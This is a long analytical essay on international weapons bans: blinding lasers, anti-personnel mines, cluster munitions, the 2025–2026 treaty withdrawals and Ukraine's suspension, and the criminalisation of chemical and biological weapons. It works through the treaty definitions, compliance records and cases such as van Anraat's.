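Most reports of lasers hitting aircrews involve civilians. American pilots reported 10,994 laser strikes in 2025, 14 per cent fewer than the year before, and 337 injuries since 2010, according to the FAA's *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026). Engadget's *Why you should never point a laser pointer at any aircraft* reports nearly 6,000 strikes in 2026 by early October, and mentions an Arizona man who went to prison for targeting American F-35 fighters. The U.S. Air Force plans to issue more than 45,000 pieces of new protective eyewear by 2029, according to DVIDS's *Robins AFB laser-focused on aircrew eye protection*. Protocol IV does not cover a pointer bought online, because it is not a weapon designed for combat.

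### Why the ban has held

One explanation is that states acted early and made blinding shameful. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, which presents the protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons, suggests that stigma helped to keep even non-parties from producing or using blinding lasers. Its claim that nobody ever produced them is too strong, since Norinco was offering one for sale in 1995. But the timing of the American decisions supports the explanation. The army was about to buy thousands of LCMS units when the campaign reached Congress, and the Pentagon said it cancelled them because it wanted to lead on a ban.

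The other explanation is that armies gave up very little. A laser works only in a straight line, smoke and dust weaken it, and the operator often cannot tell whether the beam has hit anyone. Soldiers already had rifles and guided missiles, whose effects they could see. Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare. States also kept every laser they valued. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study for the American think tank CNAS, that armies can still use dazzlers, which temporarily disable an enemy without lasting harm.

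Banning a weapon early is not enough to prevent its use. The 1899 declaration banned gas shells before anyone had a working one, but armies used gas within sixteen years because they thought it would help them win. Low military value does not fully explain why blinding lasers were stopped, either. The United States had funded laser weapons for two decades and, without the campaign, would probably have issued some to its troops. Other armies would then have wanted them too. The campaign probably stopped the weapon when governments had little to give up by banning it.

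The United States also had a selfish reason to agree. Its forces depended heavily on pilots and soldiers using optical sights, and the Marine Corps worried that enemy lasers would stop its troops from looking towards the enemy. Experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting had predicted that rich countries would keep their lead in these weapons for 20 or 30 years at most.

Several scholars have tried to explain why some weapons bans succeed. Scharre and Lamberth weigh how much states want a ban against how feasible it is, and summarise earlier lists of factors by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. The table applies the main factors to blinding lasers.

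| What helps a ban | Proposed by | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon has little military value | all of them | yes, as far as anyone knew in 1995 |
| Other weapons can do the same job | Crootof | yes |
| Armies have not yet deployed it widely | Watts | yes |
| Military doctors cannot treat the wounds in the usual way | Watts | yes |
| It causes unnecessary suffering | Crootof, Scharre and Lamberth | disputed, but most states thought so |
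| The public and campaigners oppose it | Watts, Crootof | yes |
| The ban is narrow and clear | Crootof, Scharre and Lamberth | narrow, but unclear for sensor lasers |
| It builds on an earlier ban | Crootof, Scharre and Lamberth | yes, the CCW and its rule on suffering |
| The states that matter most join | Crootof, Scharre and Lamberth | yes, including the United States and China |
| States can check compliance | Scharre and Lamberth | only through their own intelligence |

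Watts also considers whether a weapon is new, but finds that attempts to regulate new weapons have had mixed results. He thinks powerful states often try to restrain weapons that could upset the balance of power, but rarely succeed. Blinding lasers did not threaten that balance.

Almost every factor favoured this ban, so this case cannot establish which mattered most. Nor is it an independent test of Scharre and Lamberth's list of factors, because they used the laser ban as one of their examples when drawing it up. They and the two legal scholars agree that military value matters most, and the drafting in Vienna supports this view. A rangefinder, a sensor laser and a blinding weapon can all burn a retina in the same way, but the delegates exempted the first two because their armies wanted to keep them.

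## Landmines and cluster munitions: bans without inspectors, 1997–2026

The Vienna conference that adopted the laser protocol in October 1995 reached no agreement on landmines. It reconvened in Geneva and adopted a revised mine protocol on 3 May 1996. Armies could still lay anti-personnel mines, but the mines had to contain enough metal for a detector to find them, and armies had to fence and watch their minefields or use mines that destroy themselves. Dozens of governments wanted a complete ban by then, but under the consensus rule the governments that relied on mines could block one.

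### Leaving the consensus forum

An Austrian diplomat, Werner Ehrlich, drafted a complete ban during the CCW conference because he was frustrated by the lack of progress there. In October 1996 Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. The final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so the United States could not block the treaty by objecting, as it could have in the CCW. It asked for an exception for Korea, a delay of up to nine years, and permission to keep the anti-personnel mines that it packed together with anti-tank mines. The other delegates refused, and the United States did not sign.

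Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions after the CCW parties failed in 2006 to agree on negotiating a ban. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *2008 Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) records the conferences that followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. Delegates adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008. The CCW parties worked on their own text for nearly seven weeks that year without reaching agreement. In 2011 about 50 states, many of them supporters of the new convention, used the consensus rule to block a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980.

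Supporters negotiated only with willing states, which let them quickly get two complete bans with no exceptions for particular countries and no reservations. The drawback was that the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas joined neither treaty.

The mine ban may still have influenced some states that did not join it. Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the United States used banned mines only once in the treaty's first quarter-century, in Afghanistan in 2002, produced no new ones, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The treaty may not be the only reason, since American forces had little need for mines in the wars of those years. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that removes geographic limits on American mine use.

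### What makes a mine anti-personnel

The Mine Ban Treaty, published by the United Nations Mine Action Service as *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and able to injure or kill. The definition depends on who sets off the mine. A mine that a soldier fires by cable when the enemy appears is lawful, because the victim did not trigger it. Connecting the same mine to a tripwire makes it an anti-personnel mine.

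The CCW's 1996 protocol had defined anti-personnel mines as "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. The Oslo text dropped "primarily", a word that a manufacturer could have used to get around the ban by claiming that its mine had some other main target.

Mines meant for vehicles remain lawful. Armies often fit them with anti-handling devices, which explode if someone tries to lift or disarm the mine. A person sets off such a device, so the definition might have covered many vehicle mines. The definition's second sentence therefore provides that a vehicle mine does not become an anti-personnel mine "as a result of being so equipped". The treaty limits this exemption to devices that react to tampering or other intentional disturbance, so it does not cover a device that goes off when a farmer accidentally kicks the mine.

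Parties have never agreed on whether the treaty bans anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses. Some have a tilt rod, a thin upright pole that sets off the mine when a vehicle pushes it over, but a person walking through long grass can push it over too. Others have tripwires, or pressure plates that a running adult might set off. The ICRC and the campaigners hold that a mine with such a fuse is an anti-personnel mine, even if it is labelled an anti-vehicle mine. Some parties, including Britain and France, have held that the treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines at all.

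The wording mostly supports the campaigners. The exemption covers mines designed for detonation by a vehicle "as opposed to a person", but either can set off a tripwire. The exemption also applies only to the anti-handling device, so the main fuse still has to pass the basic test. The other side can argue from the word "designed" that a manufacturer who intended the mine for tanks did not design it for people. The same word causes the same difficulty with white phosphorus shells under CCW Protocol III.

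### Verbs and deadlines

Each party to the Mine Ban Treaty promises "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do so. It must destroy its stocks within four years of becoming bound, except for the minimum number of mines it needs for training in detection and clearance. The treaty does not provide for extending this deadline. Each party must also clear the mined land under its control within ten years, but the other parties can extend that deadline by up to ten years at a time. Both this treaty and the cluster convention require parties to punish violations under national law.

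The treaty's list of prohibited acts includes acquiring mines, so a party can violate it by accepting them from a non-party that is free to supply them. In November 2024 the United States, a non-party, offered anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a party. The treaty's members, then meeting in Cambodia, warned that receiving the mines would put Ukraine in "direct violation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anti-mine treaty signatories slam US decision to send mines to Ukraine*.

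The Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids the same acts, including assistance, but allows longer for destroying stocks, with a deadline of eight years and extensions of up to four. Parties have ten years to clear contaminated land, with extensions of up to five. The convention also addresses alliances, which the mine treaty does not mention. Article 21 allows a party's troops to fight alongside a non-party that might use cluster munitions, as long as the party does not use them itself or expressly request them when the choice of munitions is its own. Many NATO governments wanted this because their forces regularly operate with American ones. A British officer can therefore plan a joint operation in which an American unit decides to fire cluster shells.

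The limits of "assist" remain unclear. Between July 2023 and October 2024 the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine, and some apparently passed through Germany, a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, as ThePrint reports. Under the convention, a transfer involves both physical movement and a change of ownership, so Germany could argue that it transferred nothing. It is harder to say whether letting the shipments through counts as assistance.

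### Five tests for a cluster munition

The governments that began the Oslo talks had promised to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", which left open whether some kinds were acceptable. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) settles this with a broad definition and a few exclusions. It defines a cluster munition as any conventional munition designed to scatter explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It excludes munitions that scatter flares, smoke or chaff (strips that confuse radar), those with electronic effects, those built exclusively for air defence, and those that have all five features listed in the treaty.

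The table applies these features to the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an American bomb for use against columns of vehicles. It releases ten canisters, each of which throws out four small warheads that search for a vehicle's heat and shape as they fall.

| Required feature | Reason for it | Sensor Fuzed Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | limits the area hit | fails: 40 warheads |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | rules out large numbers of small bomblets | fails: about 3.4 kg |
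| Each detects and engages a single target | stops blind bombardment of an area | passes |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | destroys a warhead that finds no target | passes |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | makes it harmless if self-destruction fails, for example when a battery runs out | passes |

The bomb passes three of the five tests, including the most technically demanding one, but is still banned because a munition must pass all five. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which carries two target-seeking submunitions of several kilograms each, passes all five, so Germany could join the convention and keep the shell.

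The cluster convention defines banned weapons by exclusion. It lists the features that make a weapon lawful, so the designer of a new weapon that scatters small explosives must include all of them to avoid the ban. This addresses Captain Crozier's 1899 warning that if a treaty named two features of a bullet, designers would look for a third. The negotiators could draft the convention this way because they had decades of experience with cluster munitions and knew which dangers they wanted to remove.

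Some governments had proposed a simpler test, a maximum share of submunitions that fail to explode, but evidence from Lebanon weakened their case. In 2006 Israel fired M85 submunitions there that had self-destruct fuses and a claimed failure rate of about 1 per cent or less, but clearance teams estimated that around 10 per cent had failed. The convention instead requires several safeguards together but sets no reliability standard for any of them, so a poorly made self-destruct mechanism would still meet the requirement.

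The cluster convention does not apply to mines, so only the mine treaty can cover scattered mines. Neither treaty covers a dispenser that drops only anti-vehicle mines, unless their fuses make them anti-personnel mines, in which case the mine treaty applies.

### Compliance without an inspectorate

Neither treaty has an inspectorate like the OPCW, and no one routinely checks parties' declarations on site. A new party reports to the UN Secretary-General within 180 days on its stocks, mined areas, destruction programmes and national laws, then updates the report by 30 April each year.

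Under the Mine Ban Treaty, a party that suspects another of laying mines can ask for an explanation, which the accused state must give within 28 days. The accuser can then take the matter to the next meeting of the parties, or propose a special meeting, which takes place if a third of them favour it. At the meeting, the parties can vote by simple majority to send up to nine experts. The team must give at least 72 hours' notice and may stay for up to 14 days, with no more than seven days at any one site. The accused state must give the team access to the relevant places but may protect sensitive equipment and information. After the experts report, the parties can ask the state to correct the problem by a certain date.

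No state has a veto over this procedure, which makes it stronger on paper than the Security Council route in the Biological Weapons Convention. But no such mission is known to have taken place. Reports of new mines on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, both parties to the treaty, are still unconfirmed, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). In a case like this, experts could learn a lot from the age and condition of the mines. The cluster convention does not establish such missions, but its parties can request clarification and may create further procedures.

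Private organisations do much of the checking instead. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines publishes the annual Landmine Monitor, and its partner coalition publishes a similar report on cluster munitions. Researchers compare official declarations with photographs, hospital and clearance records, press reports and social media. This method works best for detecting use of the weapons, because explosions, victims and remnants are hard to hide.

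It can sometimes reveal production too. Ukraine had long said it did not make anti-personnel mines. The 2026 Monitor reports, based on social media posts, that a Ukrainian organisation has mass-produced 3D-printed mines since at least June 2025. TASS relayed this in *Kiev produces, uses prohibited mines in breach of its commitments*. Publishing a finding that is awkward for the campaign's European friends counts in favour of the Monitor's honesty, although it is a campaigning body with an interest in the ban.

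Its researchers have no right to enter a factory or depot, so they often have to leave questions unresolved. The 2026 report lists the United States only as "possibly" having used mines. According to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), the listing rests on images suggesting that American aircraft dropped anti-vehicle mines in Iran in March 2026. The system, GATOR, normally scatters anti-personnel mines alongside the anti-vehicle ones.

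### Stocks, casualties and use

The treaty's clearest success is the destruction of stockpiles. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying theirs, more than 55 million mines in all, and that 157 of the 162 parties now declare that they hold none. Greece and Ukraine still have stocks in violation of the treaty. Ukraine has over 3.3 million mines that it should have destroyed by June 2010, long before Russia's full-scale invasion. In 2023, the parties to the cluster munition convention finished destroying their declared stocks, which had totaled nearly 1.5 million munitions containing about 179 million submunitions.

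Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, up from about 4,700 in 2022 and the most since 2020. The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* reports that 1,955 of them were killed, and that 84 per cent of those whose status was known were civilians. Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines, recorded 1,891 casualties, and Syria 1,602.

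These figures are a poor measure of whether states obey the ban. They include people hurt by anti-vehicle mines, unexploded shells and mines that soldiers laid decades ago. They also cover Syria and Myanmar, which are not parties to the treaty. Syria's total rose by more than half largely because refugees went home to contaminated land.

The evidence on use is more direct. Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia, all non-parties, laid anti-personnel mines in the period the 2026 Monitor covers. Leaving aside the unconfirmed reports from the Thai–Cambodian border, Ukraine is the only party whose forces the Monitor names as users. Armed groups, which a treaty among states does not bind directly, also used mines in several countries, including Colombia, Myanmar and Mali.

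Mines Action Canada (2026) reports at least 1,063 cluster munition casualties in 2025, 946 from attacks and 117 from remnants. At least 927 were in Ukraine, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). DanChurchAid, a Danish aid organisation that clears mines, lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as confirmed users in 2025 and the first half of 2026. None of them has joined the convention. Compliance among its parties has therefore been good, but states outside it are fighting the wars with the heaviest use.

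### The withdrawals of 2025–2026

Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which no state had done before. Lithuania had never used or stockpiled cluster munitions, but its government wanted the option because of the threat from Russia. *Cluster Munitions: States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) reports that at least 47 countries condemned the decision. In March 2025, less than two weeks after the withdrawal took effect, the defence ministers of the three Baltic states and Poland recommended leaving the mine treaty too. Finland's government followed in April.

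| State | Treaty | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Convention on Cluster Munitions | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mine Ban Treaty | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mine Ban Treaty | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mine Ban Treaty | 20 February 2026 |

Campaigners see Lithuania's first exit as a precedent that made the others easier. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, argues that the mild political consequences made further departures almost inevitable. The order of the exits is consistent with this view, but all five governments cited the same threat, so they might have left the mine treaty anyway.

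Both treaties have the same withdrawal clause. A state must notify the other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and fully explain its reasons. The withdrawal takes effect six months later, unless the state is then in an armed conflict, in which case it stays bound until the conflict ends. Poland gave notice on 20 August 2025, so its withdrawal was due to take effect on 20 February 2026. Only a war already under way on that date would have kept Poland bound by the ban on anti-personnel mines.

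The drafters wanted to stop states from dropping the ban just when it mattered. But the rule also gives a state that fears war a reason to leave while it is still at peace, because if it waits to see whether it will need mines, it may be unable to leave. The withdrawing states remain parties to the CCW's 1996 mine protocol, so they must still follow its rules on detectable mines, marked minefields and self-destruction.

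### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty as its neighbours did, because withdrawal would not have taken effect until its war with Russia ended. On 18 July 2025 it announced instead that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty. Human Rights Watch reports that the suspension was to last as long as the war and that Ukraine justified it by citing Russia's extensive use of mines.

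General treaty law offers some support for a suspension, because it allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change in circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Ukraine was at peace when it ratified in 2005, and its opponent is not bound by the treaty.

But the treaty's drafters did foresee war. The parties promised "never under any circumstances" to use these mines, and the withdrawal clause expressly keeps a state bound during a conflict. A right to suspend would make that clause pointless, since a state at war could free itself from the ban immediately instead of waiting. The legal case against Ukraine is therefore strong, even if its military reasons are understandable.

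Austria, Belgium, Colombia, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland were among the states that filed formal objections, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. In December 2025 the annual meeting of the parties, which Ukraine did not attend, concluded that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". It called on Ukraine to "further engage" but imposed no penalty, and Ukraine went on making and using mines. The meeting expressed only "regret" over the five lawful withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said this was too weak.

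### The dispute over military value

In a joint statement, the four defence ministers pointed to a sharply increased threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). The departing states have long borders to defend against a larger army that uses mines freely. Mines can slow infantry, channel an attack towards prepared defences and hold ground that a small army cannot watch. Dense Russian minefields did much to stall Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023, so the military value of minefields is not in serious doubt.

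It is less clear how much the anti-personnel mines added. In *Legality and Reality*, a brief from an Estonian think tank, Delval and Rogers (2025) discuss the tactical role of landmines in general and point out that the treaty never covered anti-vehicle mines. A party can also use mines that a soldier detonates by command. The states leaving the treaty therefore have to show that victim-triggered mines add enough to the lawful ones to justify the harm to civilians. One plausible benefit is that they stop enemy engineers from removing anti-vehicle mines by hand, though anti-handling devices already do this in part.

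In Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu*, Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International says that during Poland's withdrawal nobody presented data showing that anti-personnel mines had held back Russian troops in Ukraine. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the campaign against mines, doubts that mines are much use in a war dominated by drones. Other critics argue that mines will not deter Russia and will mostly endanger the people who live near them.

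Ploszka is right that governments should have published their evidence, but their failure to do so does not show that the mines are useless. Both armies in Ukraine keep laying them, which suggests that commanders find them worth the effort. Drones support both sides of the argument, because Ukraine also uses them to lay mines. On the evidence so far, anti-personnel mines probably offer a modest advantage over the weapons the treaty allows, and no government has shown that the advantage is large. The danger to civilians depends heavily on how armies use the mines. A fenced and mapped minefield is easier to avoid and clear than mines scattered by drones during a battle.

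States leaving the treaty plan to acquire large numbers of mines. The National reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from domestic manufacturers, more than a quarter of the number destroyed under the treaty. Polish officials have raised the possibility of exporting some to allies. Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028.

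## Making the prohibited act a crime for individuals, 1993–2026

Poland's criminal code sets a sentence of up to ten years in prison for making weapons that international law forbids. The Mine Ban Treaty binds only states, but under this code a Polish factory manager who produced anti-personnel mines risked prison until Poland left the treaty in February 2026. A manager can now make the mines if the government orders them.

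Unless national law makes it a crime to produce a banned weapon, the police may have no grounds to act until someone is hurt. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin and released it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, but producing sarin was not yet a crime under Japanese law. Parliament made it one in April 1995.

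### Duties to pass criminal laws

*National Implementation Measures* (Pearson and Sims, 1998) compares Article IV of the BWC with the later rules. The article obliges each party to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the making and keeping of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere under its control. It does not mention crimes or penalties, so a party could claim that an administrative regulation was enough. It also does not mention citizens who work on such weapons abroad. Later review conferences urged parties to extend their measures to these citizens, but the recommendation was not binding.

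Article VII of the CWC is more exact. Each party must forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids to a state, including by "enacting penal legislation", and must not permit such activity in any other place under its control. It must also extend its criminal law to its own nationals wherever they are. Dutch law must therefore make it a crime for a Dutch chemist to work in a foreign nerve-agent plant. The convention does not require Dutch law to cover the chemist's non-Dutch colleagues there, even if they later settle in the Netherlands.

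Article 9 of the Mine Ban Treaty and Article 9 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions both require "penal sanctions" for prohibited activity by people, or on territory, under a party's jurisdiction or control. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention*, a legal guide from about 2008 to a proposed treaty on chemical and biological crimes, likens the mine treaty's clause to the CWC's rule on nationals abroad. This reading is reasonable, but the clause does not mention nationality, and a government could argue that a citizen living overseas is outside its control. The CCW's 1996 mine protocol requires criminal penalties only for people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians by breaking its rules, and its laser protocol requires none.

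Governments were slow to pass these laws. In June 1998, more than a year after the CWC took effect, only 34 of its 108 parties had told the inspectorate about their laws. The inspectorate thought 18 of the texts it reviewed were thorough enough to enforce the convention, and 13 of those covered acts by nationals abroad. Many more parties have legislated since then. Pearson and Sims found that some countries seemed to have outlawed only the chemicals in the schedules. In such a country, someone who poisoned a person with epibatidine, the unlisted frog toxin, would not be committing a chemical weapons offence.

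Britain's 1996 act covered everyone in Britain and British people overseas, but it left a gap. Someone in London who advised a foreigner on making nerve agent abroad committed no offence, because the foreigner had not broken British law and so there was no crime to assist. Parliament closed the gap in 2001.

The Security Council went further in April 2004, a few months after the exposure of a Pakistani-led network that sold nuclear technology. Resolution 1540 requires every UN member, including states outside the BWC and the CWC, to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against private involvement in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The laws must cover making, acquiring, possessing, transporting, transferring and using them, as well as helping or paying for any of this. The requirement concerns only "non-State" actors, meaning people and groups not acting under a state's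 lawful authority, so it does not cover an official who runs a secret weapons plant for a ministry.

The resolution also leaves each state to write its own offences and penalties and has no provisions on extradition. Many countries will extradite a suspect only for an act that is a crime in both countries. If one state bans all toxic chemicals intended as weapons and another bans only those on a list, a suspect in a case involving an unlisted chemical may be safe from extradition in the second. Punishments also vary. The commentary cites New Zealand, where the maximum sentence was ten years for using biological weapons and life for using chemical ones.

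### Weapons in the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, made it a crime in wars between states to use poison or poisoned weapons, the gases and similar materials named in the Geneva Protocol, or bullets that expand or flatten in the body. It took the wording for each crime from older rules.

Earlier drafts of the Rome Statute named chemical and biological weapons. Some governments would not accept that unless nuclear weapons were also listed, the nuclear powers refused, and the negotiators dropped all three. The 1998 text still covers most chemical weapons because it repeats the Geneva Protocol's wording on gases. The court's definition of the crime requires a substance that normally causes death or serious damage to health, which excludes ordinary tear gas. Biological weapons are harder to bring under the 1998 text, although a prosecutor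 could argue that a toxin is a poison.

The parties have since amended the list twice, at Kampala in 2010 and in New York in 2017.

| Weapon | Crime in wars between states | Crime in civil wars |
|---|---|---|
| Poison, poisonous gases, expanding bullets | since the 1998 text | 2010 amendment |
| Biological weapons, non-detectable fragments, blinding lasers | 2017 amendment | 2017 amendment |
| Anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, nuclear weapons | not listed | not listed |

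The 2010 change mattered because the 1998 text did not list the use of gas in a civil war as a crime. Officials who gassed civilians at home could already be charged with the general crime of attacking civilians, but those who gassed only rebel fighters might not be. The 2017 crime of using blinding lasers repeats the definition in Protocol IV, including its limit to unenhanced vision, so a soldier who blinds a sniper looking through a telescopic sight probably does not commit it.

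The statute also covers weapons missing from its list that cause superfluous injury, but only if an annex names them, and the parties have never written that annex. A commander who lays anti-personnel mines therefore commits no listed weapons crime, though aiming them at civilians is a crime, as it would be with any weapon.

Each amendment applies only to the parties that accept it. The court can normally try a crime committed on a party's territory whatever the suspect's nationality. But it cannot try the added crimes if they are committed by nationals of a party that has not accepted the amendment, or on that party's territory. If states A and B both belong to the court but only B has accepted the amendment on blinding lasers, the court cannot try A's soldiers for using such a laser inside B. The Kampala conference recorded its understanding that the same exemption covers states outside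 the court. The court can therefore try the new crimes mainly when the suspects' own governments have accepted the relevant amendment. Well under half of the court's members had accepted the 2010 amendment by 2025, and fewer had accepted those of 2017.

All the entries use the verb "employing". A war crime has to be connected with an armed conflict and break the rules on how to fight it, and storing a weapon does neither. Under the statute, people who help with a crime, including by providing the means, can be punished, but as a rule only if their purpose was to make the crime easier to commit. A separate clause covers anyone who knowingly contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose. Both clauses require that someone at least attempted to use the weapon, so they do not apply to a supplier whose customer only stockpiles it.

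### The man who supplied Iraq

In the 1980s, before the CWC existed, the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, an ink solvent. Iraq turned it into mustard gas and used it against Iranian troops and against Kurds in Iran and Iraq. Van Anraat lived in Baghdad for years to avoid arrest, returned to the Netherlands in 2003, and was in custody by the end of 2004.

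Dutch prosecutors charged him with complicity in war crimes and genocide. In December 2005 the judges found that he had known what Iraq would do with the solvent, convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. They acquitted him on the genocide charge because the evidence did not show that he knew the regime intended to destroy the Kurds as a group. An appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years in 2007, and in 2009 the Supreme Court reduced it by six months because the case had lasted too long.

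According to the commentary, the case suggests that people who sell the ingredients can be prosecuted for complicity in war crimes. The charge succeeded against van Anraat because Iraq had used the gas, many of its victims could be identified, and he was a Dutch citizen. If Iraq had kept all of its mustard gas in storage, the same sales for the same purpose would not have made him an accomplice to a war crime.

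### The Harvard Sussex draft

In 1996, the Harvard Sussex Program began work on a treaty that would punish people for making or keeping chemical or biological weapons, as well as for using them. The research group was directed by Julian Robinson and Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had investigated the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The group completed the draft in August 1998 with three law professors, James Crawford, John Dugard and Philip Heymann. *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Meselson and Robinson, 2004) contains the full text.

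Article I creates eight offences. A person commits one by knowingly doing any of the following:

1. developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, keeping or transferring a biological or chemical weapon;
2. using one;
3. preparing to use one;
4. building, acquiring or keeping a facility intended to produce them;
5. assisting, encouraging or inducing someone to do any of these things;
6. ordering or directing someone to do them;
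7. attempting any of these offences;
8. threatening to use such weapons.

The first five follow the CWC closely, and the weapon definitions copy those in the BWC and the CWC, including the general purpose criterion. The draft sets no minimum quantity, for much the same reason that Western governments opposed thresholds in the BWC talks. It leaves prosecutors to decide which cases are trivial.

"Knowingly" means that the accused understood what they were doing, even if they did not know that it was illegal. This is hard on scientists who work with dual-use equipment, so the draft gives a defence to anyone who "reasonably believed" that the conduct was not prohibited. A technician who grows anthrax in a vaccine institute and has seen nothing to suggest another purpose could use this defence, but it could not be used by the technician's director, who has ordered equipment for milling dried spores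 and filling bomblets.

Acting as an official or on a superior's orders is no defence. According to the commentary, a subordinate would need grounds other than the order itself to prove a reasonable belief that the work was lawful. However, the commentary also states that a head of state and certain other senior officials would keep their immunity from foreign courts while in office.

The draft's rules on jurisdiction would have made the biggest change. A party would have to be able to try offences committed on its territory, by its nationals or with the aim of harming it. If the weapons had been used, the party would need jurisdiction regardless of who or where the victims were. For all eight offences, it would need jurisdiction over any suspect on its territory whom it did not extradite. On learning that a suspect might be in the country, it would have to investigate and, if the facts justified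 it, make sure that the suspect could not leave.

The state would then have to extradite the suspect or, "without exception whatsoever", send the case to its own prosecutors. The prosecutors would still decide whether the evidence was good enough, as in any other serious case. A state could not refuse extradition solely because it regarded the offence as political, but it could refuse if it had strong reasons to think the request was a pretext for persecution.

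Treaties on hijacking, hostage-taking and torture already work this way. OPCW's *CBW Criminalisation and Universal Jurisdiction* (2001) notes that Britain relied on the torture treaty when Spain asked it to extradite Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile. The BWC and the CWC have no such rule. A 1998 convention on terrorist bombings has one, but it exempts armed forces on official duty and attacks that a government carries out within its own country. According to the Meselson Archive's *International Criminal Law*, no international law makes individuals liable for what the chemical and biological treaties forbid. That claim is fair for making and keeping the weapons, but too broad for using them, given the Rome Statute.

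### Who backed it, and why it stalled

The Netherlands presented the draft to the European Union's working group on international law in January 2002, and delegates agreed to take it back to their governments. In April Britain listed the idea among possible measures against biological weapons, and in November the Foreign Office said it was ready to see the proposal taken forward. The next step was for a group of states to bring a text to the UN General Assembly, but no group is known to have done so.

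No government seems to have explained why. Notes from a meeting of lawyers and officials in Cambridge, *Workshop on International Criminalization of Biological and Chemical Weapons* (1998), record doubts that ministries could later have shared. Some participants expected states without nuclear weapons to ask why a chemist should be a criminal but a nuclear bomb designer should not. Others thought the draft exposed too many people to prosecution, or that "peaceful purposes" was too vague for a criminal law, since one country might punish work that another considered innocent. One worried that scientists would be less willing to defect from a secret programme if they faced trial abroad.

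The drafters answered some of this by pointing out that states had already banned chemical and biological weapons by treaty but had not banned nuclear weapons in the same way, so the draft only attached personal responsibility to existing rules. The reasonable-belief defence also came out of the Cambridge discussion. By 2001 there was also talk of a narrower approach that would punish only the use of biological weapons with "lethal intent". The OPCW article objected that this would help legitimise germs meant to sicken people without killing them, which the BWC forbids.

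Resolution 1540 probably took away much of the remaining interest. After the attacks of September 2001, governments worried most about terrorists, and the resolution dealt with them without exposing any government's own officials to foreign prosecution. Reluctance to expose officials cannot be the whole explanation, because many of the same governments had accepted that risk for torture. But torture treaties do not cover work in defence laboratories, where a foreign prosecutor might disagree with a government about what counts as protective.

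### Four people and a secret plant

Suppose state A secretly makes mustard gas. A chemist runs the production line in a government plant. A supplier in state B sells A the thiodiglycol, knowing what it is for. A commander keeps the filled shells ready, then fires them at enemy troops when A goes to war with a neighbour. An official of A approves the programme and later the attack, then goes on holiday to state C. Every state involved is a party to the CWC and the Rome Statute, and A will not prosecute its own people. The last column assumes that the Harvard Sussex draft is in force for all of them.

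| Person | When | National laws under the CWC | National laws under Resolution 1540 | Rome Statute | Harvard Sussex draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | peace | crime in A, which does nothing | no, works for a state | no | yes, in any party the chemist visits |
| Chemist | war | same | no | possibly, as an accomplice | yes |
| Supplier | peace | yes, B must have a law against it | probably, as a private seller | no | yes |
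| Supplier | war | yes | probably | possibly, as an accomplice | yes |
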